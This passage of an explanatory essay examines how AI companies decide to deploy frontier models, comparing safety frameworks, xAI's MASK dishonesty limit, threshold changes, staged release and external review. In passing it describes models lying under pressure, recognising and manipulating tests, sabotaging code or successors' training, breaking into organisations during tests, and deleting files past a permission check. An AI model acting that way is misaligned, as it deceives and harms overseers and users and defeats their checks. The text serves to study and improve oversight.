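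The rule also compares releasing a model now with never releasing it, and leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose a release would bring £100 million of benefit, with a 1% chance of £5 billion of harm. The expected gain is £50 million, so the rule favours release. But if six more weeks of tests would cost £10 million in lost benefit and catch half of the dangerous cases, waiting would raise the expected gain to about £65 million. Waiting is most valuable when the harm would be irreversible.

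Adding up benefits and harms also hides who gains and who loses. Suppose a model brings £400 million to its developer and customers, and costs £300 million to people who never used it. The sum favours release, but the people who lose had no say and get no share of the gain. The organisations that AI agents broke into during tests in the summer of 2026 were in roughly this position. A developer can compensate people for lost money but not for their deaths. It could instead limit the risk to each outsider, however large the total benefit. HSE limits individual risk in this way, and its limit is stricter for the public than for workers.

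### Capability, behaviour or judged risk

Few companies would publish a calculation like this. They publish frameworks with gates, which are conditions a model must meet before the company goes further. A gate can depend on capability (what the model can do), measured behaviour (how often it misbehaves in tests) or judged risk (what somebody concludes from all the evidence).

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), bases deployment decisions on two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI then doesn't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and it then needs safeguards even during development.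 OpenAI applies these thresholds to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but has no separate category for misalignment.

The misalignment thresholds in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also measure capability. The company defines these thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Capability thresholds help a company decide when to worry about alignment, but they can't show whether a model is aligned. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

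Anthropic relies mainly on judgments of risk. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy still has capability thresholds, but they determine which argument a developer should make. The misalignment threshold also depends on use, and covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge. For these systems, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that they won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, partly because future models may be able to detect and manipulate tests.

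At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals' models would create much of the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

| Framework | Main gate | How it deals with misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Capability | No separate category |
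| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Capability, then judged risk | Thresholds for the abilities a misaligned model would need |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Judged risk, with capability and usage thresholds | A strong argument against catastrophic sabotage |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | Judged risk | Tests for tendencies such as deception, with no published limit |

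All four cases require human judgement. Although OpenAI's threshold is about capability, a person still decides whether the safeguards have minimised the risk "sufficiently". None of the four companies now has a published limit on how often a model may misbehave, though one did until the summer of 2026.

### A dishonesty rate below one half

xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) makes deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. For example, a tester might ask a model whether a product has a fault, then tell it to act as the maker's spokesman and ask again. If the model knows the truth but changes its answer, it has lied.

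xAI's limit on measured lying used a graded notion of alignment, because a model could lie in 49 cases out of 100 and still pass. The test pushes models to lie, so a model that lied in 49% of cases might lie far less in ordinary conversation. But xAI did not explain how a limit of one half follows from the risk of losing control of an AI. Its limit for answering restricted questions about biology and chemistry was ten times stricter, at 1 in 20.

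The LessWrong forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That seems a little too strong, since an honest model would be much easier to supervise. Still, a model could answer every question on MASK truthfully and sabotage code when nobody asked about it. xAI warned in the framework that a system may behave differently if it recognises a test, but the criterion did not allow for that.

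xAI (2025) repeated the criterion word for word in its December framework. The following April, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reported measuring lies on a modified version of MASK. The criterion didn't specify a version, so even this fixed number depended on a test that the company could change.

xAI (2026) dropped this criterion, including both MASK and the 1-in-20 limit, from the framework that took effect on 30 June. The company now deploys a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This allows xAI to consider evidence that a single score would miss, but people outside the company can't easily check whether a model meets the new condition, as they could with the old one.

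### For and against a fixed line

A fixed threshold is attractive mainly because outsiders can check whether a model meets it. An outsider with access to Grok could ask it the questions and count the lies, whereas two experts may never agree on whether a safety case's argument is "strong". A company that sets a threshold also commits to it before knowing which model it will block.

A company can aim for a passing score instead of the property the test is supposed to measure. xAI penalises lying and other harmful tendencies during training, partly in situations designed to provoke them. This is a good way to make a model more honest, but the more those situations resemble the test, the less we can infer from a good score about honesty elsewhere.

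A pass/fail line at 50% also treats nearly identical models differently. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can move a rate near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction. A model that scores 49% passes and one that scores 51% fails, even though they may not really differ. Telling a true rate of 49.9% from one of 50% would take about a million questions. A model that scores 2% also gets the same approval as one that scores 49%.

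Detailed rules can also turn out to be the wrong rules. Anthropic reviewed its compliance after the first year of its policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, because its staff wanted to improve the tests. The policy also required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level, but the tests in one area were not designed to establish one. Anthropic (2026) reproduces this review, in which the company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months. Running a better test late is probably safer than running a bad one on time, but outsiders have less reason to rely on a company's next deadline if it responds to missing one by extending it.

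Most of these problems are worse when passing the test is enough for release. Suppose instead that a high misbehaviour rate blocks release, but a low one doesn't guarantee it or count as proof that the model is safe. A company then gains less by gaming the test, and the difference between a rate of 2% and one of 49% can still count in the wider judgement.

### Moving the line

A threshold can't constrain anyone who is free to change it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable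 levels".

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. If a rival has only adopted one better safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

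The argument about rivals is serious, but it weakens the promise when competition is fiercest. Mowshowitz reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

Anthropic made two further changes shortly before the August 2026 risk report. In May, it narrowed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to models that can substitute for the scarce human experts such weapons now require. In July, it revised its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up to at least twice its earlier rate for reasons that probably include automation. The revision clarified that the second condition refers to the actual rate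 of progress. For example, if progress would have slowed to a quarter of its earlier rate without AI tools, and the tools make it four times faster, the rate stays the same and the condition isn't met, even though AI is responsible for most of the progress.

Anthropic explains that it wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, when each generation of AI speeds up the next, and that steady progress might well stay steady. This distinction is reasonable, but the timing is awkward because in February the company had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

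Mowshowitz considers the new wording on AI research harder to parse but fine. The change on biological weapons worries him more, because somebody might find a way to make a weapon that doesn't involve replacing an expert. His broader criticism is that he now takes such documents seriously but not literally. He expects the company to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it is technically below it.

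Anthropic did roughly the second of these in February, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a sabotage risk report anyway. So discretion can make a company more careful than its rules require. But a commitment is only useful when it stops a company from doing something it thinks is safe. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds even then, because people in a hurry to release a model will find excuses.

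He thinks companies should sometimes be able to loosen a rule, since nobody would dare to write a strict one if it could never change. But he wants much stronger evidence before they do it, especially when a release is pending. A company could apply this by letting a looser threshold take effect only for models it hasn't started to train. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, and the company logs them publicly, but it can publish a change on the day it takes effect.

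### Releasing in stages

A company either approves or rejects each proposed release, but it can narrow the proposal. It can let a few staff use a model before the rest, give selected customers access before the public, or withhold the most dangerous features. xAI's June framework provides for "tiered availability", in which only trusted partners and government agencies might get a model's full functionality.

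In a recent example, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company announced on 30 November that it would delay releasing its latest model and limit employees' use of it. Amodei explained that the classifiers meant to block misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic was also still testing a model and strengthening the monitoring and controls around it before full internal use. It may extend the delay if it isn't "satisfied" with its progress by January. Anthropic was using its discretion, though cautiously, because no published number determines when it will be satisfied.

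Starting with internal use is a sensible precaution against misuse, because employees are less likely than outside users to want a biological weapon, but it makes less sense as a precaution against misalignment. Anthropic expects the near-term risk of catastrophic sabotage to be greatest for systems that AI companies use extensively in their own work, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors. Internal use may therefore be the most dangerous stage for misalignment, so a company should restrict what the model can reach as well as who can use it. Johnson reports that Anthropic will try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones, and Anthropic's August risk report describes a review before internal deployment.

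How fast a company can expand a deployment depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose the cache agent has completed 3,000 test jobs without a wrongful deletion. By the rule of three, its rate of wrongful deletions is probably below one in 1,000, so a pilot of 30,000 jobs should produce an average of at most 30. At £200 each, these would cost £6,000, which is a reasonable amount to spend for what the company learns. If the pilot produces no wrongful deletions, the company can expand tenfold again by the same reasoning.

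Now suppose that each failure would be a disaster, and the company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure in the next stage. After 3,000 clean jobs, the next stage could contain only one job. A count of clean jobs can justify rapid expansion when failures are minor, but hardly any when they are catastrophic. Expanding faster would then require other evidence, such as good reasons to believe that the fault is absent, as in the calculations for driverless vehicles.

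Deploying in stages also helps only if the company can return to an earlier stage. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within minutes. Once the company has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so publication should come last, if it happens at all.

### What one failure changes

Suppose the agent completes 30,000 jobs without incident in the pilot, and then deletes a file that another team needed. The company's conclusion should depend on what it had claimed.

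A single failure disproves a safety case's claim that the agent never fails this way, however many later jobs succeed. A claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 may still be true. But one failure in about 30,000 jobs raises the upper bound on the rate from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300, so the evidence no longer quite supports that claim. Roughly 17,000 more jobs without such a failure would support it again.

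A failure can also show that the company misunderstood the system. Suppose it was 95% confident in its safety case, which relied on the permission check. If the case is right, the chance that a deletion gets past the check during the pilot is one in 1,000. If the case is wrong, perhaps because the agent has learned to delete files by a route that the check doesn't cover, the chance is one in five. After a deletion gets past the check, the probability that the case is right is

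$$\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.2}\approx9\%$$

One file worth £200 has reduced the company's confidence from 95% to 9%. If the safety case had predicted failures like this at about the rate they occurred, the company's confidence would hardly have changed. So the size of the damage is a poor guide to how worrying a failure is. A cheap failure that the safety case had practically ruled out matters more than an expensive one it had predicted. Anthropic's lower confidence in its August risk rating, after incidents its tests had given no sign of, follows the same logic.

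Nobody knows on the first day which kind of failure has occurred. The cautious response is to return to an earlier stage of deployment while someone reads the logs, and to expand again only if the explanation fits the safety case. xAI says it may reassess a model after a serious incident, an updated version, a riskier use, or a reason to think the basis for accepting the risk has changed. Its framework leaves open whether the model stays available during the reassessment, except that xAI may shut it down temporarily if leaving it running would unjustifiably increase the risk.

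### Evidence before standards

The companies that decide whether and how widely to deploy a model also profit from deploying it. Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of AI development. Johnson reports that Anthropic has already given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. A natural next step would be for outsiders to set a common standard and check whether each company meets it.

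In September 2026, Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that this gets the order wrong, because people can't agree on a standard until they share an understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies do about it and how well that works. She thinks the companies' claims are too vague to verify, so the most urgent task is to produce much more evidence. In her view, outside investigators should form hypotheses and test them, as scientists do, instead of marking a company's safety case as right or wrong.

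She also wants them to publish the evidence behind their conclusions wherever possible. Companies rarely share details with competitors in private, for social and legal reasons, so they learn about one another's methods mostly from public documents, which usually leave out the practical details needed to copy them. Publication would also allow input from scientists who stand to suffer from a catastrophe but not to gain much from faster progress, and who might weigh safety against speed differently. It would also let people judge whether an evaluator investigated carefully or favored the company, which they can't do if the evaluator reports only that the risk is low.

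This last point applies to evaluators inside companies, whose access benefits the public much less if their findings stay private. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review whenever a risk report omits information that matters to the overall assessment and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The company must also arrange a public or private review of all or part of a report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The July change to the threshold therefore also affected when an outside review is required without such a request.

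Full openness isn't possible. Cotra acknowledges that METR published an account of its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code. Detailed descriptions of tests could also help a developer train a model to pass them, or help a model recognise them.

Cotra's argument is strongest for detailed technical standards, such as how much monitoring an agent needs or how low a misbehaviour rate should be, and weaker for simpler rules. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target has proved useful although it began as rough guesswork. A government could similarly require AI companies to publish their limits, their test results and every change to either, before anyone knows what the right limits are. This would also produce some of the evidence she is asking for.
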